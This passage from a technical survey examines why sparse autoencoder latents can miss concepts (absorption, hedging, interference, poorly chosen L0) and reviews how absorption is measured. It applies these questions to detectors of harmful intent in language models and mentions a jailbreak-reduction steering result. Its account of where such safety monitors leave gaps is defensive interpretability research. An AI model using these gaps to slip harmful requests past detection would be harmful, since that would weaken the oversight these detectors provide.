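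To test whether the model uses the shared direction, the researchers also ran an ablation test, setting one latent at a time to zero. They measured the effect on the logit of the correct letter, which is the model's raw score for it, minus the average logit of the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE would not change the output. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while setting any other latent to zero changed it by less than 0.5.

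To check whether this effect came from another part of latent 1085's output, such as the meaning of the word, the researchers removed the component along the probe direction from the latent and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect. So on "short", the model relies on the "starts with S" component of latent 1085 for the first letter, even though anyone would label that latent "short".

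The example shows that absorption can happen in an SAE trained on a real model and that it affects which latents matter for the model's output. However, spelling fits the theory unusually well because a word fully determines its first letter, which makes the nesting perfect. Few safety-relevant concepts are nested so neatly.

### Two results that test the theory's reach

The proof gives no minimum for the sparsity penalty. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives one, but for a different event that it also calls absorption. In its model, the children of a family, such as apple, banana and pear, share a parent direction v. Each child i also has its own direction rᵢ, perpendicular to v and to the other children's own directions. The child's full direction is v + αrᵢ, where α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active, the activation is k times v plus α times the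 sum of their own directions.

An SAE could use one latent for each active child. With a penalty of λ per active latent, this costs λk and leaves no error. It could also use a single latent for v, which costs only λ but loses the children's own directions, a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper once

λ ≥ λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 when two children are active and about 0.31 when five are.

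Above this threshold, the SAE keeps a latent for "fruit" and can no longer tell apples from pears. Absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, has almost the opposite effect, because the "fruit" latent stops activating on apples but the reconstruction loses nothing. Of the two, only absorption harms a detector of the general concept. The formula also does not apply to a word like "short", where only one child is active (k = 1). Both options then use one latent, but the shared direction adds error, so no penalty is high enough to favour it.

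An appendix to *HiPACE* acknowledges that the theorem does not predict latents that skip part of a concept. It attributes them to the dynamics of L1 training, although the BatchTopK experiment produced them without an L1 penalty. The evidence for the threshold is mixed. SAEs trained on synthetic data changed strategy close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160m, a small language model, Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test failed, with a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to differences in family size, developed another measure based on decoder directions, and applied it unchanged to new word families, where the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This may be good evidence that decoders reflect word families, but it does not help predict how often a general latent will miss a case.

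A more basic difficulty is that training may not reach the arrangement with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In the runs without nesting, about eight features were active at a time. In the other runs, some or all of the features formed parent-child pairs. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, for only two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent along the parent and another along the joint direction, as in the table above.

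Plascencia found that none of 200 SAEs recovered all the features and none had a latent that merged two of them, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. The cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and latents were active roughly 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Plascencia also doubled the length of training at one setting, which made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small random batches as is more usual, also produced no full recoveries and no merges, although a third of them had too few latents to recover every feature.

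These results do not rule out absorption, partly because the definition of a merge is strict. A latent counts as merged only if two features account for nearly all of its direction and its cosine similarity with each is at most 0.9. If latent 1085 consisted only of "short" and a small component of "starts with S", it would be too close to "short" to count as merged. The test also examines decoder directions, not whether a parent latent stops activating. The effect of nesting is unclear too, because the nested children were also much rarer than other features.

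The experiment shows that absorption can occur only once the SAE has learned a recognisable general latent, which can then fail to fire on some inputs it should cover. In these runs, the SAE mostly had not learned one. SAEs trained on language models evidently do learn such latents for at least some features, since Chanin and colleagues found one or two latents for each letter that were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest. That result does not establish whether they also learn one for harmful intent.

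### A prediction for harmful intent

Neither Chanin and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues measured absorption on harmful intent, so the following is a prediction from the mechanism. Suppose harmful intent is the parent feature and requests for help with weapons, fraud and self-harm are its children. If an SAE has a latent for each kind of request, each latent's decoder direction could include the general harmful-intent direction as well as its own specific one. The main latent for harmful intent would then activate weakly or not at all on these three kinds of request but still activate on harms too rare to have their own latents, so it would tend to miss the common harms.

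A dense probe on the reconstruction should lose little or nothing in this case, because the reconstruction still contains the general direction and only the latent that writes it has changed. The loss that Smith and colleagues measured on reconstructions of unfamiliar prompts would then need a different explanation.

For the prediction to hold, the model must represent harmful intent as a feature separate from the specific harms. The success of dense probes does not by itself show this. If each harm had its own perpendicular direction and there were no parent feature, a probe along the sum of those directions would still separate harmful from harmless prompts. An SAE that recovered every harm perfectly would then have no general latent, even though no absorption had occurred. However, a probe built from separate harm directions would fail on kinds of harm absent from its training data. The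 dense probe's near-perfect score on unfamiliar prompts therefore favours a shared direction, unless those prompts covered much the same kinds of harm as the training data.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of a shared direction. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm on the outputs of attention blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. Steering the model away from this direction also changed its behaviour, reducing the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak attack, from 94% to 50%.

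The probes are not very reliable. Each was trained on only ten harmful prompts, with ten Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples, so the shared direction may partly reflect differences in style between the two datasets. Average accuracy was 90% on held-out prompts but 65% on other datasets, and the words with the highest scores included "say", "top" and "stopped". The study also reveals little about the children, because a probe can separate weapons requests from harmless instructions without using whatever distinguishes weapons from fraud.

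A child feature must also be active only when its parent is. Weapons as a topic are not a child of harmful intent, because history books and news reports discuss them without that intent. A latent for the topic whose decoder included the harmful-intent direction would cause an error on all of these texts. A request for instructions to build a weapon would be a suitable child, but only if the model represents the request as a feature distinct from the topic. Both features must also be active on the same token, since an SAE encodes each token separately. If the specific harm is active on the word "bomb" and harmful intent only on the last token of the user's turn, the latent for the specific harm cannot absorb harmful intent. Absorption would be more likely on that last token if the model gathers both kinds of information there.

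Finally, absorption requires the dictionary to contain a general latent as well as specific ones. Weng and colleagues found no general latent for harmful intent in their SAEs. If Gemma Scope lacks one too, its narrow latents might still carry a general direction, but the missed detections would be due to a missing latent rather than absorption.

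## How absorption is measured

Testing that prediction requires a way to distinguish absorption from other reasons a latent might miss a concept. Researchers use two metrics for this, both developed for spelling. Each starts from a concept with known labels, identifies the latents that ought to detect it, and examines the cases those latents miss. The original metric uses the model's output to decide whether another latent has taken over that role, while the newer one uses the directions that latents write.

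### The ablation metric

Chanin and colleagues designed the original metric for their first-letter task. For each letter, the procedure is as follows.

1. Put single-token words into a spelling prompt and record the activation at each word. Train a dense probe for the letter on 80% of the words and keep the rest for testing.
2. Find the main latents with k-sparse probes. Start with the best single latent, and add another as long as this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
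3. Collect the test words that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much the logit of the correct letter, relative to the other letters, would fall if each latent were set to zero.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

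The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Step 2 prevents the metric from counting ordinary feature splitting as absorption. In one layer-0 SAE, for example, one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and the split is easy to see on inspection. Adding the second latent raises the F1 score by about 0.08, whereas each further latent adds less than 0.01. For the letter N, which has no such split, every increase is below 0.01.

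The researchers chose the three thresholds by inspecting examples, and expect similar results with thresholds of 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 gain, 0 to 0.05 for cosine similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead. The cosine test mainly saves computation by excluding latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter. Most absorbing latents they found had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15, so "short", at 0.12, is typical.

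Chanin and colleagues consider the metric conservative. It ignores partial absorption, because a main latent that fires even weakly counts as working. It also misses cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction, because none of them has a clear lead. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention has by then copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word no longer changes the answer.

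### The projection metric

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. Its absorption test, which David Chanin helped write, selects the probe and the main latents much as before, trying up to ten latents. It then calculates how much each latent adds along the probe direction.

Let v be the probe direction and dᵢ the decoder direction of latent i, both scaled to length 1. If the latent has the value fᵢ, it contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · v). Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total contribution of the absorbing latents, which are other latents that contribute a positive amount and pass certain thresholds. The score for a word is

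A / (A + M),

provided that M is smaller than a · v, the projection of the activation itself, and that A makes up at least a set share of a · v. Otherwise the score is 0. The final result is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus this average, so that higher values are better.

This score captures partial and shared absorption, but it is weaker evidence about the model than ablation. It shows that a latent writes in the probe direction, while ablation also shows that the model's answer depends on that latent.

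The thresholds matter more here than in the ablation metric. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum share of 0, a minimum cosine similarity of −1 and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so any latent with a positive contribution counts. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) describe stricter settings in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. For full absorption, every main latent must be off, and the largest other contributor must supply at least 40% of the activation's projection and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. They also use a fractional score that allows up to three absorbing latents, each with a similarity of at least 0.1. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), SAEBench reports an absorption fraction, intended to detect partial absorption, alongside its main score. Two papers that cite a SAEBench absorption score may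 therefore report different quantities.

Ten invented words that start with S show how far the versions can diverge. Suppose the probe classifies all ten correctly, each activation has a projection of 10 on the probe direction, and removing a latent affects the answer in proportion to that latent's contribution.

| Word | Main latent | Other latents | Missing from reconstruction | Ablation metric | Full absorption | Fraction, strict settings | Fraction, SAEBench's listed settings |
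|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary words | 10 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "sun" | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "short" | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "silver" | 0 | 3 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "sphinx" | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over ten words | | | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The main latent misses three of the ten words, so its recall is 70%. All four versions count "short" as absorption. For "silver", two latents contribute equally, so neither leads in the ablation metric and neither reaches 40% of the projection. For "sphinx", the SAE has lost almost all of the first-letter information, and a single latent with a cosine similarity of 0.01 contributes the little that remains. This is a reconstruction failure, but SAEBench's listed settings give it the maximum absorption score because that small contribution is all the latents provide.

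*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simpler example of the score, in which a main latent misses three of ten words, other latents cover all three, and the score is 30%. A low score does not show that the general latent is reliable, although the paper says it does. As the "sphinx" case shows, a latent can miss many cases and still score zero under strict thresholds if no other latent covers them.

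Accidental overlap is another reason to use thresholds. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If 60 latents with random directions are active, about 30 of them contribute a positive amount, and together they add roughly half the value of a typical latent. A main latent with a similarity of 0.6 would add about as much. Real decoder directions are not random, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a score without thresholds could be substantial even with no absorption. Such a score should also rise with the number of active latents. SAEBench reports the opposite trend, so the published runs may have used stricter settings than those listed.

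### Measured rates

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. They applied the ablation metric to Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and to SAEs they trained on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate rose as L0 fell and as the dictionary widened. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17.

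SAEBench covers a wider range, with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs that have 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 1,000. Absorption again fell as L0 rose. It increased with width in every design, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. All widths had the same amount of training data, so the latents of the wider SAEs may be less fully trained, which could explain part of the increase. However, absorption also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both the 2B and 9B models.

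Both trends fit the theory. A lower L0 puts stronger pressure against each additional active latent, and a wider dictionary has room for more of the specific latents that can absorb a general one. But the L0 trend doesn't justify choosing a high L0 for detection. The main latents of high-L0 SAEs tend to have low precision, and a latent that fires on almost everything leaves few missed cases to count as absorbed.

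Differences between layers are harder to interpret. Result files from SAEBench runs in April 2025, posted on Hugging Face, give both the fractional and the full absorption score for Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In one series, the fractional score is 0.226 and the full score 0.133 at layer 0, compared with 0.176 and 0.152 at layer 19. The fractional score therefore includes a good deal of absorption that the full score leaves out at layer 0, while the two scores are close at layer 19. Hugging Face files for another Matryoshka variant give scores of 0.052 and 0.037 at layer 12, and 0.124 and 0.109 at layer 23. Scores can clearly differ between layers of the same variant, but two layers per variant are too few to establish a trend.

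The metrics also depend on how well the model has learned the concept. SAEBench's absorption results on Pythia-160m differ substantially from those on Gemma 2 2B, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model having learned spelling and similar concepts less well. The settings in the Hugging Face files require a minimum F1 score of 0.6 for the dense probe, which presumably excludes letters that the probe cannot detect reliably.

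Another experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows how uneven a main latent's coverage can be. They tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B reports for a word by setting the true letter's main latent to zero and activating another letter's. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain the words where it failed, because setting a latent to zero has no effect if it was already inactive. The researchers did not check whether these words were the absorbed ones.

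### An independent audit

Almost all of these results concern first letters. Jakub Dvořák applied both metrics to other properties of words in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), an independent study that has not been peer-reviewed. He first repeated the spelling test on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The curve had the same shape as SAEBench's, but the rates were about a third as high. Dvořák attributes the lower rates to better training of the Gemma Scope SAEs. He found a similar curve for the last letter of a word.

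The projection and ablation metrics gave different results for the feature "starts with a capital letter". Dvořák's version of the projection metric, which looks for a single dominant latent, found one on 12% of 130 words, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the probe. The ablation metric found no absorption in 727 candidate words on Gemma 2 2B. It also found none in 273 on Gemma 2 9B, so the true rate on the larger model is probably below about 1.1%.

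Dvořák ruled out two simple explanations for the zero. Gemma 2 9B identifies capitalised words with 91% accuracy, so the model can do the task. The ablation metric also works at the layer he used, where it gave an absorption rate of 0.045 for spelling. When he made the spelling task harder, lowering accuracy to about 90%, he still measured absorption in roughly 2% to 3% of cases.

He concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption for a property like capitalisation, which the SAE probably spreads across several latents. But that spread could also explain why the ablation metric found zero absorption. The ablation metric requires one latent to have a clearly larger effect than the others, and Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The audit shows that the two metrics can disagree outside spelling, but not which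 is right about capitalisation.

The effect is also small. The 95% confidence intervals, 7.7% to 19.1% for the 12% figure and 1.4% to 8.1% for the random direction, overlap slightly. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough data, since the others had 9 to 33 words each. All the SAEs came from one collection, and Dvořák notes that he has no example where relying on the projection metric would cause a practical problem. His comparison with a random direction is still useful because it gives the metric's rate of apparent absorption when there is no concept to absorb.

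Other researchers have not filled this gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench by measuring how much its quality scores change when an evaluation is rerun with a different random seed, and whether they track the ground truth on synthetic data. Two of the scores failed several checks, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. The audit left out the absorption score on the grounds that this score diagnoses a specific failure and is not a general measure of quality.

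### Obstacles to measuring harmful intent

Neither metric transfers easily from spelling to harmful intent. A model's vocabulary contains thousands of words whose first letters nobody disputes, so a researcher can list nearly every case that a letter's main latent should cover. No such list exists for harmful requests. People disagree about borderline cases, and any dataset is a small sample, so a test can't reveal that a latent misses a certain kind of request if the dataset contains no examples of it. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the projection test from letters to families of concepts, so the method is not restricted to spelling. But the members of those families can be listed, which makes them much more like the alphabet than like harmful intent.

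Harmful intent is also harder to locate in a prompt than a word's first letter. In the spelling test, the word, its first letter and every relevant latent are at one token. With harmful intent, the main latent and a more specific latent may fire on different tokens, in which case neither can absorb the other. Comparing their maximum values over the prompt could still suggest that one had replaced the other. Testing only the token that ends the user's turn would avoid this.

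A more serious problem is that both metrics treat the probe direction as the true direction of the concept. A probe can classify almost perfectly even if its direction also reflects something else, such as the formatting differences that Smith and colleagues removed from their early data. Latents for the style of an instruction might then contribute along the probe direction and be counted as absorbing harmful intent.

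The projection metric can indicate absorption even when there is no general feature to absorb. Suppose a model represents 25 equally common kinds of harm along 25 perpendicular directions, with no shared direction, and an SAE has a perfect latent for each. Each latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a probe along the sum of the directions. Each of the first ten latents raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so all ten would count as main latents, the maximum the test allows. On the other 15 kinds of harm, all the main latents are inactive and a single other latent supplies the entire projection. The score for full absorption would be 0.6, although the SAE has recovered every feature. A high score for harmful intent would therefore be weak evidence of absorption without separate evidence that the model has a general feature.

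Ablation would provide stronger evidence, but it requires an output that depends on the concept. In the spelling test, that output is a single letter, and the correct letter is known. The nearest equivalent for harmful intent is a refusal, which can take many forms and depends on more than whether the model recognizes harm, since a jailbroken model may represent the intent and comply anyway. Asking the model whether a request is harmful would produce a one-word answer, but the result would depend on how well the model answers that question. On the spelling task, Dvořák found that the ablation metric rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection metric stayed at about 0.60.

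### Searching for absorption without labels

Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, which requires no labels and so would avoid many of these difficulties. In the toy example of full absorption, each latent's two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 1 when an SAE keeps the features separate. But the directions can also differ for other reasons. For example, when features overlap in superposition, a latent may need a different encoder direction to avoid activating on the other features. A mismatch can therefore suggest which latents to examine, but it doesn't establish absorption.

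Another approach compares the effects of latents on later layers. The latents for "short" and "starts with S" both carry the information that a word starts with S, but under full absorption they never fire on the same token. One could therefore search for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects on the latents of a second SAE further along in the model. This works only if the second SAE does not have the same absorption. Otherwise, its own latents for "short" and "starts with S" respond separately, and the shared effect disappears.

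This method did not work when researchers tried it on Gemma 2 2B. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated, and others fired together on a suitable prompt. Pairs of single-word latents caused another problem. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, even though neither absorbs the other. Pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both high and low similarity scores, so no cut-off could separate them from the rest.

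### Feature sensitivity

Gaps in a latent's coverage are easier to detect if one doesn't also try to identify their cause. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. The paper gives the example of a latent for harmful requests, where looking only at the texts that activate it cannot show which requests it misses.

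For each latent, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, was given 15 short passages that activate it and wrote ten new ones with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of new passages on which the latent fires. The model was given no description of the latent, so a failure to fire can't be the result of a wrong description.

The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

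The generated passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the originals without telling them which were which. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. The failures were therefore mostly real gaps in coverage.

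Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found the same decline with width in all seven designs in the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption, which the researchers describe as a special case of poor sensitivity, also gets worse with width and improves with a higher L0. This does not show that absorption is the main cause of the lower sensitivity, because a wider dictionary also produces more feature splitting, and a latent that covers only part of a concept may miss passages that seem similar to a human reader.

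The test may also overlook the gaps that absorption causes. If a harmful-intent latent doesn't activate on weapons requests, its examples will concern other harms. The new passages would probably resemble those examples, so the latent could score well despite missing weapons requests.

Rare concepts are another problem. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired on fewer than 15 passages in two million tokens of general text, where requests for help with a crime are likely to be uncommon. They also required each latent to keep firing on most of its examples when those were cut to about ten tokens on either side of the activating token, which could exclude a latent that depends on the whole prompt. Of 10,000 latents sampled from the million-latent SAE, 2,061 passed both filters. To test a latent for harmful intent, researchers would need to collect examples from chat data, keep the full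 prompts, and choose which kinds of harm to include without regard to what the latent already detects.

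## Superposition, polysemantic latents and correlated concepts

Absorption requires a parent feature and a child feature, but an SAE can represent a concept poorly even without such a pair. This can happen when the model's feature directions overlap, when the dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, or when training allows too few latents to fire at once.

### Interference

Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions wⱼ with strengths xⱼ, and a latent meant for feature i has the encoder direction e and bias b. Before the nonlinear step, its value is

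e·a + b = xᵢ(e·wᵢ) + Σ xⱼ(e·wⱼ) + b, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is the interference from other active features. It disappears only if e is perpendicular to all of their directions, which cannot be true for every latent when there are more features than dimensions.

Suppose a latent's direction e points exactly along a harmful-intent feature that has strength 1 when present, and the latent fires when its reading is above 0.5. If a harmless prompt has three other features at strength 1, each overlapping with e by 0.2, the reading is 0.6 and the latent raises a false alarm. If the prompt is harmful and the three overlaps are −0.2, the reading is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the latent misses it. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but causes more misses.

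When many features are active, their contributions partly cancel. With 20 other features at strength 1, each overlapping by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the latent misses 13% of harmful prompts and fires on 13% of harmless ones. With overlaps of ±0.04, both rates fall to about 0.1%. Accidental overlaps in a wide residual stream are smaller still. In Gemma 2 2B, the interference from 60 random directions at strength 1 would typically total about 0.16. But interference grows with the strength of the other features, and would be about 0.8 if they were five times as strong as harmful intent. Weak features are therefore most at risk, along with features whose directions lie close to many related concepts.

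A dense probe also reads along a single direction, so it faces the same interference. The probe for harmful intent was still almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts, so there is a direction along which interference does little damage, and the architecture allows a latent to use it as its encoder direction. Overlap in the activations therefore can't be the whole explanation for this concept. We also need to explain why training did not produce a latent that reads along that direction.

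### The encoder's amortisation gap

An SAE computes each latent independently, regardless of whether other latents already account for the activation. Sparse coding, an older method, instead searches for the latent values f that together minimise ‖a − W_dec f‖² + λ‖f‖₁ for each activation a. This search is slow, so an SAE replaces it with a fixed formula learned during training. Statisticians call this kind of replacement amortisation, and the resulting loss of quality is the amortisation gap.

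In the earlier example, "French", "code" and "insult" are 120 degrees apart. If "French" has strength 1 and "code" has strength 0.4, the reading along "code" is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so a ReLU latent stays off. A search for the smallest non-negative values that reproduce the activation recovers both strengths exactly. Raising the latent's bias would not fix the problem, because the reading is −0.5 for "French" alone at strength 1 but −0.6 for "French" at strength 2 with "code" at 0.4. Any bias high enough to turn the latent on in the second case would also turn it on in the first, where "code" is absent.

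O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general result of this kind. When N features share fewer than N dimensions and two or more are active at once, a sparse autoencoder's latents cannot always recover the features' strengths, even under conditions in which an ideal search could. The readings of two active features add, so the latent for one has the right value only if the other contributes exactly zero. For this to hold for every pair, N latents would have to respond independently to N features, which is impossible for a linear map through fewer than N dimensions. In a related result, Shi and colleagues report that the width needed to read back every combination of active features grows almost quadratically with the number active at once for a single linear map, but roughly linearly for a sparse search.

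The theorem is weaker when applied to detection, because it requires exact values and a detector only has to fire. With "French" and "code" both at strength 1, the values are too low, but the right latents fire. The theorem is also a worst-case result. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a single layer can recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution if its weights start close to the true dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) instead defines an average gap over a dataset, which is more relevant to a detector because failures on combinations that never occur don't matter.

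O'Neill and colleagues ran synthetic tests with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They gave each method the true dictionary and compared the feature strengths it inferred with the real ones. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and a method that searched for the strengths separately for each input did best.

They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. For each method, a language model labelled 500 latents and used each label to try to predict which passages activate that latent. The median F1 score was 0.83 with the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 with the ordinary one. Sparse coding, which searches for the best latent activations on each input, also scored only about 0.6. The researchers attribute sparse coding's low score to poor training, but it means the amortisation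 gap alone may not explain the hidden-layer encoder's advantage.

A better encoder would not fix absorption. Replacing an SAE's encoder with a search for the best code on each input, while keeping the decoder, should make misses due to interference rarer. But an absorbed parent latent would stay off, because its child's latent already writes p + c and turning on the parent latent too would make the code less sparse.

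### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary with too few latents has to leave some features out. *Feature Hedging* shows that when an omitted feature is correlated with one that has a latent, that latent takes in part of the omitted feature instead of representing only its own feature.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and the parent feature p occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child c on 5%. A latent along p reconstructs the parent perfectly but never reconstructs the child, so the average squared error is 0.050. Tilting the latent slightly towards c adds error on the parent-only inputs in proportion to the square of the tilt, but reduces error on the joint inputs in proportion to the tilt itself, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and there is no bias, the best latent contains 0.24 parts of c for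 each part of p, and the error falls to 0.038. When the researchers trained a single-latent SAE at these frequencies, its similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. In another run, the second feature appeared on 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of inputs without it. The latent again mixed the two. An L1 penalty 100 times as strong prevented this, because a mixed latent also fires when the second feature appears alone, which reduces sparsity. With the two frequencies swapped, the latent included a negative component of the second feature. A stronger penalty did not prevent this, since a negative component never makes a latent fire more often. SAEs with a latent for each feature recovered both features correctly under either correlation.

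The sign of the contamination affects which errors a detector makes. A harmful-intent latent that contains some of the direction for drugs may fire on a pharmacist's question. If harmful requests seldom have an academic tone, the latent may contain a negative amount of that tone and respond too weakly to a harmful request phrased like a seminar question. Both errors become more likely when familiar correlations break down, as they do in OOD tests, so hedging could have contributed to the weak OOD results of the k-sparse probes. *Feature Hedging* suggests that hedging may be a core reason SAEs perform worse than supervised methods, but its experiments do not cover harmful intent.

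Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wide dictionaries, hedging comes from reconstruction error and gets worse in narrow ones, where one of the two features has no latent. A hedged latent also has roughly the same mixture of features in its encoder and decoder directions, whereas absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction unmixed.

The researchers used this difference to measure hedging in language models. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both the extended SAE and an unextended copy on the same text. If an old latent had represented part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The "hedging degree" is the average movement of the old decoder directions within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the movement within a random space of the same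 size.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, hedging was highest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but didn't reach zero even at 65,536 latents. In one case, the new latent fired on CSS (style-sheet code) in web pages, and the old latent that changed most had been tracking "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to CSS. The largest public SAEs are considerably wider than those in the test, so they may show less hedging, but they are also more prone to absorption.

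### An L0 that is too low or too high

Similar mixing can occur in a dictionary that has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied five synthetic features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The experiment started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0, the average number of active latents per input, to only 1.8. During training, the latents for four of the features each mixed in a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation between the two features. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features.

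The reason is again reconstruction. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers compared two SAEs limited to five active latents. The SAE they built from the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with mixed latents had 2.73. Choosing the SAE with the better reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

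Setting L0 too low damaged every latent in this model. Setting it too high, at 18, also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. The damage from a low L0 was also harder to undo. SAEs that began training with too many active latents recovered once the researchers lowered L0 to the right value, but those that began with too few kept many wrong latents.

The same paper proves that keeping the latents separate is not optimal when an SAE may use only one latent for two features that sometimes occur together. In its numerical example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and both features occur on another 40%. Separate latents give an error of 0.4, and mixing 40% of the second feature into the first latent lowers it to 0.154.

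In this example, however, the second feature occurs only with the first, so the features are nested. Absorption, with one latent along the first feature and another along the joint direction, would reduce the error to zero. A low L0 can thus lead to absorption if features are nested and to mixing if they are only correlated.

The true L0 is unknown for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions as a guide, because latents contaminated by the same features should have more similar directions. In toy models, this average is lowest at or near the true L0, even with superposition. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rises steeply once L0 drops below about 200. K-sparse probes also do best at roughly that L0 on the benchmark of Kantamneni and colleagues.

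Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the same value suited other layers and designs, most of them would be too sparse, including the Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 59 in which "short" was absorbed. But the guide is more useful for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range. On another layer, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The researchers take this as a sign that no single L0 suits all latents.

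These findings are hard to reconcile with the spelling results of Chanin and colleagues, where latents in low-L0 SAEs had high precision. A contaminated latent should cause false positives, which lower precision. One possible explanation is that so few latents can be active at once that each fires only on its strongest matches. Contamination would then cause missed cases instead, which precision does not measure.

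### Splitting and composite latents

As a dictionary grows, one broad latent may split into several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Someone who mistakes the comma latent for a punctuation detector will miss most punctuation.

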